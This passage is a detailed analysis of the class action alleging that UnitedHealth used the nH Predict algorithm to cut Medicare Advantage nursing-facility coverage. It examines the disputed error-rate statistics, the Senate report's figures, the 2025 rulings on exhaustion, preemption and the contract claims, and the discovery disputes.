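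The plaintiffs call the stories "remarkably similar", and most of the denials came between 8 and 19 days into a stay. Cutting off coverage at a forecast date could produce that pattern, but so could reviewing every patient after a week or two. Lawyers also tend to choose named plaintiffs whose stories support their theory.

The harm is also hard to trace to the denials. Hull's side argues that staff in a nursing facility would probably have recognized the symptoms of his stroke, which is plausible but would need medical evidence. The same is true of the claim that repeated denials led to Martin's death.

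In August 2024 the plaintiffs' lawyers warned in the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Stay Discovery* (2024) that they could lose the testimony of elderly patients if discovery was delayed, and named Perry, then 90, as an example. By September 2026, when UnitedHealth filed its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), estates had replaced Perry, Clemens and Hull in the case, and only Kell and Buckner were still suing in their own names.

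### What the "90% error rate" measures

The plaintiffs state in their opening paragraph that UnitedHealth knows nH Predict has "a 90% error rate". They base this figure on an allegation that more than 90 percent of denials are reversed, either on internal appeal or by an administrative law judge. They make that allegation on information and belief and cite no source.

The figure can only refer to denials that patients appealed, and the plaintiffs also say that about 0.2 percent of policyholders appeal.

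The plaintiffs' two figures, a 0.2 percent appeal rate and a 90 percent success rate on appeal, are compatible with almost any error rate across all denials. If UnitedHealth issued 100,000 denials, patients would appeal 200, and 180 of those would be found wrong. Nobody would have examined the other 99,800. The share of all denials that were wrong would be 0.18 percent if the unexamined ones were all correct and 99.98 percent if they were all wrong.

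The plaintiffs also took the 0.2 percent figure from the wrong population. It comes from a study by KFF, a health policy research organization, of 2021 data on Affordable Care Act marketplace plans, which mainly serve people too young for Medicare. For Medicare Advantage, KFF found that patients appealed 9.9 percent of prior authorization denials in 2022, about 50 times the share in the complaint.

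Applying the 90 percent figure to nursing facility stays is also a problem because the plaintiffs' description of it omits a step. A patient whose coverage is ending normally makes a fast appeal to a Quality Improvement Organization, the independent reviewer. The amended complaint describes 11 of these first-level appeals to named reviewers, and the patients won five. Eleven appeals by patients whom lawyers selected cannot establish a general rate, but they do not support one of 90 percent.

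nH Predict forecasts a length of stay, so measuring its accuracy would mean comparing its forecasts with the time patients needed. Even a reliable reversal rate would not show how often the forecasts were wrong, because a reversal concerns the decision to deny coverage, which UnitedHealth says a physician made without relying on the forecast.

### What reversals can show

A high reversal rate is still evidence of a problem, because it means that many patients had to appeal for care they were entitled to, at least in the judgment of whoever heard the appeal. Some will have gone home or paid for care themselves while they waited. A high rate also gives an insurer reason to examine its other denials.

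The reversal rate for appealed denials does not show that the denials patients did not appeal were wrong at the same rate. People with strong cases, or with relatives and doctors to help them, are probably more likely to appeal. A reviewer may also see records that the insurer did not have. And if UnitedHealth pays some claims to avoid contesting them before a judge, as the plaintiffs allege, some of its losses result from business decisions rather than findings of error.

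A better method is to check a random sample of denials, including those nobody appealed. The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services reviewed a sample of requests that Medicare Advantage insurers had denied in 2019. The U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024) recounts that 13 percent of the denied requests should have been approved, which would mean 84,812 wrongful denials over the year.

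The 13 percent figure comes from a sample of denials by several large insurers and covers many kinds of care. The inspector general found that stays in post-acute facilities were among the most likely to be wrongly denied, so the rate for them may be higher, though it would have to be far higher to approach 90 percent.

UnitedHealth's staff had noticed the reversals too. An internal email about a January 2023 meeting, which the subcommittee obtained, refers to "a high level of appeals and appeal overturn rates" in post-acute care. The group discussed using machine learning to flag cases likely to lead to an appeal, with the stated aim of making "the correct decision early in the process". The subcommittee's staff suspected that the company was more interested in the denials that patients would contest than in wrongful denials generally, but the emails they quote are also consistent with the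 stated aim.

### The latest national figures

Medicare Advantage insurers made nearly 53 million prior authorization decisions in 2024 and fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests, or 7.7 percent, according to the American Hospital Association's *MA insurers made 53 million prior authorization determinations in 2024*. The analysis it summarizes, KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*, reports that patients appealed 11.5 percent of denials, up from 7.5 percent in 2019, and that 80.7 percent of those appeals succeeded at least in part. Traditional Medicare requires prior authorization far less often, but it denied 22.9 percent of the requests it received.

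These numbers only slightly narrow the range of possible error rates in the earlier example. Of 100,000 denials, patients would appeal 11,500 and win about 9,300 of those appeals. The other 88,500 denials would remain unexamined, so the share of wrong denials could be anywhere from about 9 to 98 percent.

The newest figures cover 2025 and come from disclosures that CMS now requires insurers to publish. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain*, released in August 2026, reports that Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12 percent of standard requests and that 67 percent of appealed denials were overturned. The drop from 80.7 percent may not be real, because the new analysis covers only the largest insurers and uses a different data source.

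UnitedHealth had the highest denial rate in this group, at 17 percent, and Elevance the lowest, at 5 percent, according to the American Academy of Pain Medicine's *Seniors' Act and Prior Authorization in Medicare Advantage (MA)* (2026). Comparing these rates can mislead because an insurer that requires approval only for expensive or disputed care will tend to deny a larger share of requests than one that requires it for almost everything.

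In 2024, UnitedHealth denied 12.8 percent of requests but received only 1.0 per member, while Elevance denied 4.2 percent and received 3.0, according to *Call to Action* (2026) by the physicians' group ACOI. That works out to about 13 denials per 100 members at each company, which is also about the national average, based on 1.7 requests per member. By that measure UnitedHealth was not unusual, although its denials may have involved more expensive care.

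None of these national rates separates nursing facilities from other services, so the Senate subcommittee had to ask the insurers directly about nursing facilities.

### The Senate subcommittee's figures for UnitedHealth

The subcommittee opened its inquiry in May 2023 and published *Refusal of Recovery* on 17 October 2024. Its Democratic majority staff, under Senator Richard Blumenthal, wrote the report. Axios' *Senate report hits Medicare Advantage plans* (2024) places it in a series of Democratic inquiries into Medicare Advantage, though Politico (2024) noted interest in reform from both parties.

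The staff obtained more than 280,000 pages of documents from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, which together covered nearly 60 percent of Medicare Advantage members. They also asked each company how many prior authorization requests it had received and denied each year from 2019 to 2022, both overall and for three types of post-acute facility. Insurers do not have to publish that breakdown. UnitedHealth's denial rates were:

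| Year | All three types | Skilled nursing | Inpatient rehabilitation | Long-term acute care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 8.7% | 1.4% | 43.6% | 53.7% |
| 2020 | 10.9% | 4.1% | 41.8% | 50.9% |
| 2021 | 16.3% | 7.3% | 55.4% | 69.2% |
| 2022 | 22.7% | 12.6% | 71.4% | 83.7% |

The combined rate rose by about 160 percent, slightly less than the 172 percent the staff reported. Over the same years, UnitedHealth's denial rate for all kinds of care rose only from 7.3 to 7.6 percent. This contrast is the staff's strongest evidence for their finding that an overall rate can hide a large change in one service.

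The combined rate covers prior authorization for all three types of facility. Weighting each facility's rate by its number of requests reproduces the yearly totals, which confirms this. The combined rate leaves out home health care and counts initial denials, some of which patients later overturned.

### Why the Senate figures do not measure shortened stays

A prior authorization denial rate measures how often the plan refused to approve care in advance, not how long it covered the care it approved. Ruth, the invented patient with the broken hip, would count as an approval in the Senate data even though her coverage ended in the third week. Lokken would too, if UnitedHealth approved his care in advance. The rate could have risen from 8.7 to 22.7 percent with no change in how long patients stayed, or remained at 8.7 percent while UnitedHealth cut every stay in half.

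The plaintiffs blur this distinction in their 2026 motion when they write that UnitedHealth denied more than a fifth of claims where providers had found "continued" post-acute care necessary. The Senate figures concern admission, and UnitedHealth says it now uses nH Predict only after admission.

The denial rates are more relevant to the plaintiffs' claims about prior authorization, since until May 2023 naviHealth's reviewers ran nH Predict reports when they referred requests to physicians. But the cause of the rise is still uncertain. Multiplying the rates by the number of requests gives about 22,000 denials in 2019 and 74,500 in 2022. Skilled nursing facilities account for about 60 percent of the increase, and the rest came from facilities for which UnitedHealth says it never used the program. Either the program had a wider influence than the company admits, or something else was also raising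 denials.

The subcommittee's staff treat 2022 as naviHealth's first full year of managing this care for UnitedHealth, based on a March 2021 agenda about "moving" the work there, but UnitedHealth dates the start to July 2019. If the company is right, naviHealth was already managing this care throughout 2020, when the denial rate for nursing facilities was 4.1 percent. The program's presence alone would then not explain why the rate tripled by 2022, though a change in how managers used it might.

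Humana had contracted with naviHealth since 2017, yet its denial rate for requests for skilled nursing facility care fell slightly, from 7.1 percent in 2019 to 6.3 percent in 2022. naviHealth may have handled only some of Humana's requests, but the figures suggest that its involvement does not always increase denials. CVS denied between 18 and 20 percent of these requests every year, a higher rate than UnitedHealth's even in 2022.

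UnitedHealth was also testing software other than nH Predict. In April 2021 an internal committee discussed a model that sorted requests into those it could approve automatically and those that needed human review. Early tests had produced "an increase in adverse determination rate" because, according to the minutes, the original reviewers had missed evidence. The committee tentatively approved the model the next month. The minutes quoted in the report do not connect the model to nursing facility requests.

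The staff did not claim to have isolated a cause. They called the data troubling whether software or human discretion caused the denials. They relied on STAT's work for the claim that managers pressed employees to follow nH Predict, so the report adds little independent confirmation of that claim. The Association of Health Care Journalists counted at least ten citations of STAT in the report.

### UnitedHealth's response

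UnitedHealth, Humana and CVS each told the subcommittee that their automated tools could only approve requests and that physicians had to make any final denial on medical grounds. UnitedHealth also disputed that it was pushing patients from nursing facilities into cheaper home care. In 2022 the average nursing facility stay cost traditional Medicare about $14,650, compared with $1,907 for 30 days of home health visits. UnitedHealth's prior authorization requests for home care more than quadrupled in what the staff considered naviHealth's first full year.

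The company said it had begun requiring approval for home care that previously needed none, which would raise the number of requests without any change in treatment. It also cited a shorter payment period for home care, which CMS introduced in 2020, and patients' preference for recovering at home after the pandemic. The staff replied that home care use in traditional Medicare had fallen slightly in 2022. They acknowledged that their data did not show how many home care patients had first been refused a nursing facility.

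The report's most direct evidence about nH Predict is a January 2022 presentation on naviHealth. Its notes describe a care coordinator who "completes nH Predict to determine optimal [post-acute care] placement" while the patient is still in the hospital. UnitedHealth told the subcommittee on 10 October 2024 that, if the notes meant the program decided admissions to nursing facilities, they were wrong. Druga's declaration is consistent with that denial, but by her account reviewers were still running nH Predict in January 2022 on the requests they referred to physicians.

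## Which claims survived dismissal in 2025

On 20 May 2024, UnitedHealth asked the court to dismiss the whole case. It argued that the patients had sued before finishing Medicare's appeals, and that federal Medicare law displaced all seven of their state-law claims. On 13 February 2025, Judge Tunheim of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota accepted much of both arguments but let two claims go ahead (*Memorandum Opinion and Order*, 2025).

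At this stage Tunheim had to take the plaintiffs' allegations as true, so he made no findings about how UnitedHealth used nH Predict. He wrote in the background section that UnitedHealth "denies any use of nH Predict", which overstates the company's position. Its lawyers told him three weeks later that UnitedHealth used the program for other purposes but not to make coverage decisions.

### Whether the patients had to finish Medicare's appeals

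A person whose claim "arises under" the Medicare Act normally needs a final decision from the Secretary of Health and Human Services before suing in federal court, a requirement called "exhaustion". For these patients, that meant appealing all the way through the Medicare Appeals Council, which none of them had done.

The plaintiffs replied that their claims did not arise under the Act, because they objected to how UnitedHealth made its decisions and not to the results. At a hearing on 29 August 2024, David Asp, one of their lawyers, said that if the plaintiffs won, their insurance claims could "still be denied for a separate reason" (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Motions Hearing*, 2024). Tunheim disagreed. A claim arises under the Act if it is "inextricably intertwined" with a decision on benefits, and he found that the plaintiffs' real complaint was that UnitedHealth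 had denied them coverage.

That left the question of whether he could excuse them. A court cannot excuse a patient who never submitted a claim for benefits, but all the plaintiffs had done that. It can excuse a patient from completing the appeals, and the Supreme Court's decision in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) gives three factors to consider:

- whether the lawsuit is "collateral" to, or separate from, the claim for benefits
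- whether waiting would cause irreparable harm
- whether further appeals would be futile

The plaintiffs lost on the first factor. Tunheim found it hard to imagine a claim that arose under the Medicare Act and was also wholly separate from a claim for benefits. He decided the plaintiffs could still win on the other two factors, because the Eighth Circuit, the appeals court whose rulings bind federal judges in Minnesota, had joined the factors with "and" in one case and "or" in another, and the Supreme Court had warned against applying them mechanically.

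UnitedHealth argued that a delay in paying benefits is not irreparable harm because it can be remedied later. Tunheim answered that post-acute care is different because the insurer decides on coverage before or during treatment. A patient who cannot pay has to go without care, and later payment cannot undo an injury or a death.

The judge based his finding on futility on the plaintiffs' allegations that UnitedHealth issued repeat denials and paid claims before they reached a final ruling. If both allegations are true, it would be "virtually impossible" for a patient to complete the appeals process. UnitedHealth had pointed out that some plaintiffs won their appeals and that others were still pursuing them. The plaintiffs say the new denials came after those wins, so the wins do not contradict their account.

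UnitedHealth also argued that a court could excuse exhaustion only for constitutional claims, but Tunheim rejected this argument in a footnote. Exhaustion may come up again, because his ruling depends on allegations the plaintiffs have yet to prove. UnitedHealth listed exhaustion among the 23 defenses in its answer of 27 March 2025, according to the *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion for Leave* (2026).

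### How the preemption clause removed five claims

Under the Constitution, federal law overrides conflicting state law, and Congress can also displace state law that does not conflict. The Medicare Act provides that federal standards for Medicare Advantage plans "shall supersede any State law or regulation" on those plans, apart from laws on licensing and solvency. Before 2003, the clause displaced only state laws "inconsistent" with the federal standards. Congress removed that condition, so the clause can now displace a state rule even if an insurer could easily obey both that rule and the federal standards.

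Four of the plaintiffs' claims came from common law, the rules that judges develop through their decisions, so Tunheim had to decide whether "any State law or regulation" included common law. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the Supreme Court had held that similar words in a federal boat safety law did not cover it. But that law referred to "a" law or regulation and expressly preserved common-law claims. The Medicare Act uses the broader word "any" and has no such exception, and CMS had stated that Congress meant to displace at least some common-law claims. Tunheim concluded that the clause could cover all seven claims.

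He took his test from the Eighth Circuit's *Pharmaceutical Care Management Association v. Wehbi* (2021), which concerned North Dakota laws on companies that manage drug benefits. Under *Wehbi*, federal law displaces a state law that regulates the same subject as a Medicare standard or frustrates that standard's purpose. Only a statute or a published regulation counts as a "standard." At the hearing, Asp used this definition to argue that CMS's written guidance on AI could not displace state law.

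Tunheim then looked at what he would have to decide to find UnitedHealth liable on each claim. For five of the claims, federal regulations already covered the same subject.

| Dismissed claim | What the court would have to decide | What the federal regulations cover |
|---|---|---|
| Unjust enrichment | What UnitedHealth owed for patients' care | Which services a plan must cover |
| Insurance bad faith | Whether the denials, and the use of nH Predict to make them, were reasonable | Which services a plan must cover and how it decides |
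| Oregon, Minnesota and California statutes (three claims) | Whether UnitedHealth used reasonable standards to assess each claim promptly and individually | How a plan decides and how quickly |

The plaintiffs also defended the three statutory claims by relying on *Wehbi*, in which the Eighth Circuit had let a state fill in the details where a federal regulation was very general. Tunheim declined to extend this to coverage decisions because the plaintiffs had not shown that states usually regulate them, the federal rules on them were fairly specific, and the state laws would add only a requirement to be "reasonable".

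Asp had argued more specifically that federal rules require a physician to review a denial but do not cover what happens when an insurer pressures the physician to follow an algorithm. Tunheim did not discuss that example. It is harder to dismiss than a general duty to be reasonable, because a physician under such pressure could still satisfy the wording of the federal rule.

He dismissed the five claims "with prejudice", which means the plaintiffs cannot file them again. Losing the bad-faith claims may have hurt the plaintiffs most. Courts usually award damages for breach of contract to compensate for a loss, not to punish, so the plaintiffs now have a weaker basis for the punitive damages they asked for.

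### Why the two contract claims survived

At the hearing, Tunheim asked Nicholas Pappas, a lawyer for UnitedHealth, whether the terms of the insurance contract mattered. Pappas said they mattered only because they confirmed that Medicare's regulations applied. In his ruling, Tunheim gave the terms a much larger role.

The breach of contract claim depended on whether UnitedHealth had kept its promise in the Evidence of Coverage that "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions". Tunheim reasoned that a court could decide this using "basic contract principles", without ruling on what Medicare covers. For example, a judge can find out who ended a patient's coverage without deciding whether the patient needed another week of therapy.

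This reasoning best fits the part of the sentence about who decides. In the rest of the sentence, staff decide "based on the appropriateness of care and service and existence of coverage". Tunheim left those words out of his analysis of the contract claims. Enforcing them could require a judge to assess whether the care was appropriate, which is close to the inquiry that led him to dismiss the bad-faith claims.

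The ruling applies different legal tests to exhaustion and preemption, which is why its two halves can seem contradictory. Tunheim held that all the claims were intertwined with decisions on Medicare benefits, but that two of them did not regulate the same subject as the Medicare Act. Exhaustion depends on where a dispute comes from, which here is the denial of benefits. Preemption, as he applied it, depends on which rules the court would have to use to resolve the dispute.

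The other surviving claim is for breach of the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing. The law adds this duty to a contract even if neither side wrote it down. Broadly, it forbids one side from unfairly depriving the other of the contract's benefit. For example, if UnitedHealth gave each physician 30 seconds per file and punished anyone who departed from the forecast, a physician would still technically make every decision, but members would get little of what the promise seemed to offer. The covenant could cover that conduct even if the written term does not.

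Tunheim discussed the two claims together and did not explain what the covenant would require of UnitedHealth.

### UnitedHealth's letter and the June clarification

UnitedHealth called the lawsuit's allegations "unfounded" after the ruling, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025). On 7 March 2025, the company asked Judge Tunheim by letter for permission to seek reconsideration. In the letter, Pappas (2025) argued that federal law displaced the contract claims too.

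Pappas's best point was that the promise closely resembles a federal regulation, which requires a physician "or other appropriate health care professional" to review any denial based on medical necessity. Tunheim had cited the same regulation when he dismissed the bad-faith claims. Pappas asked, in effect, how a court could judge whether UnitedHealth had kept the promise without also judging whether it had followed the regulation. He had told Tunheim at the hearing that replacing physicians with AI was "already illegal under the Medicare regulations". On this view, because federal law already forbids the alleged conduct, patients cannot sue over it under state law.

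Danas (2025), replying for the plaintiffs on 13 March, said that Tunheim had already rejected this argument. Danas relied on *American Airlines v. Wolens* (1995), in which the Supreme Court allowed customers to sue an airline for breaking its own promises, even though federal law barred states from regulating airlines' prices and services. When a court enforces a company's promise, the duty comes from the company, not the state. Tunheim's reasoning was similar, although he did not cite *Wolens*.

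The comparison has two weaknesses. First, CMS regulates the form, content and accuracy of the Evidence of Coverage, as Pappas pointed out, so the document's terms may be less voluntary than an airline's. But Pappas wrote only that the sentence about physicians "tracks" the regulation, not that CMS required it. Second, the law, not the company, imposes the implied covenant. In *Northwest v. Ginsberg* (2014), the Supreme Court held that the airline law displaced an implied-covenant claim under Minnesota law. Tunheim's opinion cites *Ginsberg*, but on a different point. The Medicare clause has its own wording and history, so neither airline case settles the matter.

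Pappas also argued that the court could not calculate damages without applying Medicare's rules. A contract claim in Minnesota requires a loss, and to measure that loss a judge would have to determine how much longer Medicare entitled each patient to stay. Danas answered that the court could avoid that question by measuring the difference in value between the plan members paid for, in which doctors decided, and the plan they received, in which AI did. The plaintiffs were still relying on this theory in August 2026, with compensation for the breach itself as an alternative.

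Pappas's last objection was that the two claims, as written, covered more than who made the decisions. They also included allegations that UnitedHealth failed to investigate insurance claims fairly, denied them unreasonably and gave inaccurate reasons. Pappas asked Tunheim, if he would not dismiss the two claims, to limit them to breaches of the Evidence of Coverage and to rule out damages based on how much care Medicare should have covered.

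On 2 June 2025 Tunheim refused to reconsider but clarified that "the contract claims are limited to breaches of EOC [Evidence of Coverage] terms". Tunheim noted UnitedHealth's question about damages but did not adopt the limit it had proposed. Magistrate Judge Elkins of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota quoted the passage in a September 2025 order.

The clarification rules out a general duty to handle claims reasonably, unless the plaintiffs can tie that duty to a term of the contract. They can still rely on terms other than the sentence about physicians. UnitedHealth Group acknowledges that they have also cited a promise to explain denials in writing. The company's document promises "a written statement that explains why we said no". If software ended a patient's coverage but the notice gave a physician's reasons, the notice might breach that promise too. But federal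 rules also govern denial notices, and Tunheim had dismissed the part of the Oregon claim about notices for that reason.

The clarification also makes the role of the implied covenant less certain. The covenant is by definition not a written term, but Tunheim did not dismiss the claim based on it. Allowing that claim is consistent with the clarification if the covenant applies only to how UnitedHealth carried out its written promises, but he did not say so. The two sides later argued over what the clarification meant for discovery.

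### Two denials under the surviving claims

To see the effect of these rulings, suppose UnitedHealth ends coverage for Ruth, the invented patient with the broken hip, on the 17th day of her stay.

In one version, a medical director reads Ruth's whole file, never sees a forecast, and concludes that a visiting therapist could treat her at home. The physician is wrong, because Ruth cannot manage the stairs to her apartment and still needs daily therapy in the facility. She has a good case for a Medicare appeal, but the surviving claims do not cover this denial, because a physician made the decision as UnitedHealth had promised. She could argue that the decision was not truly "based on the appropriateness of care", but the court would have to apply Medicare's test for coverage to decide that. She also would not belong to the proposed class, since the denial did not involve nH Predict.

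In the other version, software ends Ruth's coverage on the forecast date without anyone reading her file. The decision happens to be correct, because she has been climbing stairs for days and no longer needs daily skilled care. She would probably lose a Medicare appeal. The surviving claims still apply to this denial because UnitedHealth promised that people would make coverage decisions, and software made this one.

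She would have difficulty proving a loss. She could not easily recover the cost of staying longer, because Medicare did not entitle her to those days. She would have to argue that a plan in which physicians don't make the decisions is worth less than the one she paid for. If the court rejected that argument, she might recover no damages even if UnitedHealth had broken its promise.

If the software's decision had been medically wrong, Ruth would have both a broken promise and a nursing home bill, which is the kind of harm the plaintiffs describe. But to make UnitedHealth pay the bill, she would probably have to show that Medicare required the company to cover those days, and UnitedHealth says federal law keeps that question out of a contract case. The plaintiffs' claims for their most obvious financial losses are therefore the most vulnerable to the preemption argument.

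UnitedHealth says a physician made every denial. At the hearing Tunheim asked Asp, "This isn't farmed out to AI, is it?" Asp answered that the plaintiffs alleged it was, and that medical directors "are pressured to follow the AI recommendation". The dispute may therefore depend largely on what it means to "make" a decision. UnitedHealth can argue that a physician who signs a denial has made it, and that the promise also allows "Clinical Services Staff" to decide, which could include its nurses and therapists. The plaintiffs can argue that someone who is not free to disagree with a forecast has not decided anything. To prove that, they would need evidence about whether physicians saw the forecasts, how closely they read the files, and what happened to those who disagreed.

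## The dispute over the scope of discovery, May 2025 to February 2026

On 16 May 2025, three months after Tunheim let the two contract claims go ahead, the plaintiffs served 19 requests for production and 12 interrogatories on UnitedHealth. They wanted to know who built nH Predict and why, what UnitedHealth expected to save by buying naviHealth, how managers judged staff, and how many patients had lost coverage. Unless a request gave other dates, it covered the period since 14 November 2017, two years before the start of the proposed class period.

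UnitedHealth responded on 30 June. It offered documents for six of the 19 requests, mainly the eight plaintiffs' own records and its training materials and policies, and refused the other 13. The plaintiffs later attached these responses to *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents*.

Some of UnitedHealth's objections were fair, such as its objection to the plaintiffs' request for reports on its "use of AI generally", which could include software for running its buildings. Another objection was circular. UnitedHealth said it did not use nH Predict to deny coverage, so it should not have to produce records about other patients until a judge had ruled on the eight plaintiffs' own claims. But the plaintiffs wanted those records to test UnitedHealth's claim about nH Predict.

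### The request to split discovery

On 21 August UnitedHealth asked Elkins to split discovery into two stages ("bifurcation"). The first would cover whether nH Predict had replaced physicians in decisions to deny the eight plaintiffs care in skilled nursing facilities. UnitedHealth would then move for summary judgment. The second stage, with expert evidence and discovery about the class, would begin only if the plaintiffs survived that motion.

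UnitedHealth argued that this would save time and money. It called the question "straightforward" and "limited". If the evidence showed that physicians had made all the decisions about these eight people, neither side would have to pay for discovery about a much larger group.

The plaintiffs replied that two stages would mean more motions and delay. They also pointed out that UnitedHealth had not asked for a split earlier in the case. A party that wants to change the schedule must show "good cause", and the plaintiffs said UnitedHealth's long wait showed a lack of diligence.

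Elkins heard and denied the motion on 4 September. Her written order, from the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, followed on 8 September. She accepted that splitting discovery can make sense when a narrow issue might end a case cheaply, but UnitedHealth had the burden of showing that it would suffer without a split, and she gave several reasons why it had not done so.

The promised savings depended on UnitedHealth winning summary judgment. If it lost, the plaintiffs would have to go through discovery and summary judgment twice. A split could still be worthwhile if UnitedHealth was very likely to win, but Elkins did not estimate its chances.

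Elkins also cited UnitedHealth's resistance to discovery. The company had resisted it when the parties first planned the case and again at the scheduling conference, and in August 2024 it had persuaded the court to pause discovery. After Tunheim's ruling, it left many of the plaintiffs' requests unanswered and then asked for a split. Elkins also thought the proposed first stage was too broad, since it would have meant litigating the entire case for the eight plaintiffs before starting on the class.

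Elkins also thought that nobody could cleanly separate evidence about the class from evidence about the merits, meaning whether UnitedHealth broke its promise. She cited *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), in which the Supreme Court said that deciding whether to certify a class usually involves questions "enmeshed" in the plaintiffs' underlying claim. UnitedHealth had already left requests unanswered because it thought they concerned the class, although many also concerned the merits. Elkins expected that splitting discovery would produce more such disputes.

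For example, if a manager had told all medical directors not to depart from the forecast, Gene Lokken's estate could argue that the physician who ended his coverage had not really made the decision. The instruction would also help show that thousands of patients had a common claim. Without such evidence, the estate might have only a file with a physician's name on the denial, and UnitedHealth would have a much better chance of summary judgment.

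Elkins also rejected UnitedHealth's reading of Tunheim's ruling. She wrote that she could not "conceive of a reading" of his orders that limited discovery to the named plaintiffs.

The plaintiffs had filed their own motion to compel answers, but Elkins denied it as premature and told the two sides to negotiate.

### What UnitedHealth later said it had asked for

In February 2026 UnitedHealth Group accused the plaintiffs of misrepresenting its request. It said it had wanted the first stage to focus on whether nH Predict replaced physicians, and had not tried to limit that stage to the named plaintiffs' claims. It added that it had offered discovery on broader issues and that the plaintiffs had refused to discuss what they needed.

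This is hard to reconcile with UnitedHealth's August brief, which Elkins quoted in her order. The brief defined the first-stage question as whether nH Predict had replaced physicians in decisions "related to the named Plaintiffs' care in skilled nursing facilities". The June responses also objected to requests that went beyond the named plaintiffs' claims. UnitedHealth repeated that objection in its amended responses of 20 November, eleven weeks after Elkins refused the split.

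UnitedHealth's account has some support. According to the plaintiffs, UnitedHealth's proposed first stage of discovery would have included training materials and policies, which also applied to other patients. The documents might therefore have covered more than the eight plaintiffs, even though the question for summary judgment was limited to them.

### A new schedule

On 12 September the two sides filed the *Amended Rule 26(f) Report* (2025), a joint planning document. The plaintiffs wanted to keep the existing limits of 50 interrogatories and 50 document requests for each side, and 120 hours of depositions, in which lawyers question witnesses under oath before trial. UnitedHealth proposed 25 interrogatories, 25 document requests and 10 depositions, because Tunheim had dismissed five of the seven claims.

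Elkins kept the higher limits. At seven hours each, 120 hours would allow about 17 depositions. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Amended Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2025), which she signed on 2 October, also gave the parties until 24 October to discuss how to search UnitedHealth's files. They had to produce most of the documents for the first set of requests by 27 February 2026, and fact discovery would close on 11 December 2026. Elkins warned that a party objecting to a request as too burdensome had to support the objection.

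### Choosing whose files to search

Large companies rarely search every file they hold. Instead, the lawyers choose "custodians", the people whose email and documents they will search, and then agree on search terms. A search string combines several terms. For example, a hypothetical string could find every message with "nH Predict" within ten words of "denial". Lawyers then read the results to decide which documents answer a request and which they can withhold as confidential legal communications.

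The choice of custodians determines whose mailboxes are searched, which limits what any search string can find. On a call on 14 October, UnitedHealth proposed as custodians Thomas Edmonson, who trained medical directors, and the medical directors assigned to the named plaintiffs' cases. The plaintiffs objected that this brought back the limit Elkins had rejected less than six weeks earlier.

In a letter on 22 October they listed other people whose files they wanted searched, including those who:

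- developed or introduced nH Predict
- set review policies and performance goals
- decided on the purchase of naviHealth
- handled government investigations

The plaintiffs also narrowed ten of their requests and limited "post-acute care" to skilled nursing facilities, inpatient rehabilitation facilities and long-term care hospitals.

The two sides disagreed about who should name the custodians. UnitedHealth asked the plaintiffs for names. The plaintiffs said the parties' agreement on electronic documents gave this job to UnitedHealth, which knew who held the relevant files. The plaintiffs had asked for organizational charts in May, but UnitedHealth refused to produce any until November.

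UnitedHealth made its first written proposal on 27 October, three days after the deadline for discussing the subject. It named 15 custodians, all medical directors or people who trained staff. On 15 December it added one more but rejected five others the plaintiffs had suggested.

Grant said in a sworn declaration that the parties had "agreed" on the 16 custodians and 22 search strings. The plaintiffs' January motion contradicts her on the custodians. In it, the plaintiffs accepted the search terms for two of their requests but asked Elkins to add two physicians, Richard Van Dam and Jaclyn Arends, as custodians. They also said the searches did not cover most of their other requests.

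### From 51,448 documents to 5,509

UnitedHealth ran the searches on the 16 custodians' files from 1 July 2019 onward and found 51,448 documents. It removed duplicates and used "email threading", which groups the messages in a conversation so that reviewers do not have to reread the same text. That left 37,749 documents, about 27 percent fewer, for lawyers to review.

By 4 February 2026 UnitedHealth had produced 5,509 documents in three batches, according to Grant. The first two batches came from sources such as the plaintiffs' case files, and only the third came from the custodians.

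| Date | Documents | Pages | Main contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 August 2025 | 1,038 | 18,690 | The named plaintiffs' records |
| 31 October 2025 | 459 | 1,513 | Training materials and policies |
| 26 January 2026 | 4,012 | 34,731 | Custodians' files |

Part of the early delay was routine, as UnitedHealth had said it would not produce documents until the court issued a protective order, which restricts the use of confidential material. The court issued the order on 21 August, and UnitedHealth produced the first batch four days later. But nearly three-quarters of the documents arrived on 26 January, two days before the plaintiffs filed their new motion. The plaintiffs said they had not had time to review them properly.

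UnitedHealth's lawyers were still reviewing the 37,749 documents in February, so the total would rise. Grant put the cost so far at about $156,000, including data processing and lawyers' fees, or roughly $28 for each document produced. That is small compared with the billions of dollars in damages that one of the plaintiffs' lawyers has spoken of, though broader searches would have cost more.

The number of documents is also weak evidence of whether UnitedHealth searched the right files. UnitedHealth said the custodians included the physicians who decided whether the named plaintiffs' stays would continue and the people who trained staff for such reviews. It did not mention any managers who set length-of-stay targets. If two of those managers had discussed the 1 percent target only with each other, these searches would probably have missed the messages.

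UnitedHealth also said it had offered the records of a statistically valid random sample of the putative class, and that the plaintiffs never responded. If those records included forecasts, they could have helped show how often coverage ended near the forecast date. They would have been less useful for finding out what managers told their staff.

### The complaints about incomplete answers

UnitedHealth offered more in its amended responses of 20 November than it had in June. It added organizational charts, the criteria it used to evaluate medical directors, and a count of the notices ending coverage in skilled nursing facilities. It also agreed to search the custodians' files for documents on how staff used nH Predict. It still refused seven of the 19 requests outright, and the plaintiffs said several of its answers had been incomplete or misleading.

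In May 2025 the plaintiffs asked about UnitedHealth's "Responsible AI Board". They say the company first refused to produce documents because it "claimed the Responsible AI Board did not exist". In its June response, UnitedHealth made the narrower objection that it had no internal organization "titled" the Responsible AI Board. It also objected that the request was irrelevant and too broad.

In November UnitedHealth wrote that it understood the request to mean its Artificial Intelligence Review Board, but still refused to produce anything. The June statement may have been literally true, but it was not very candid if UnitedHealth's lawyers already knew which body the plaintiffs meant. The plaintiffs waited almost five months for confirmation that a board with a similar name existed.

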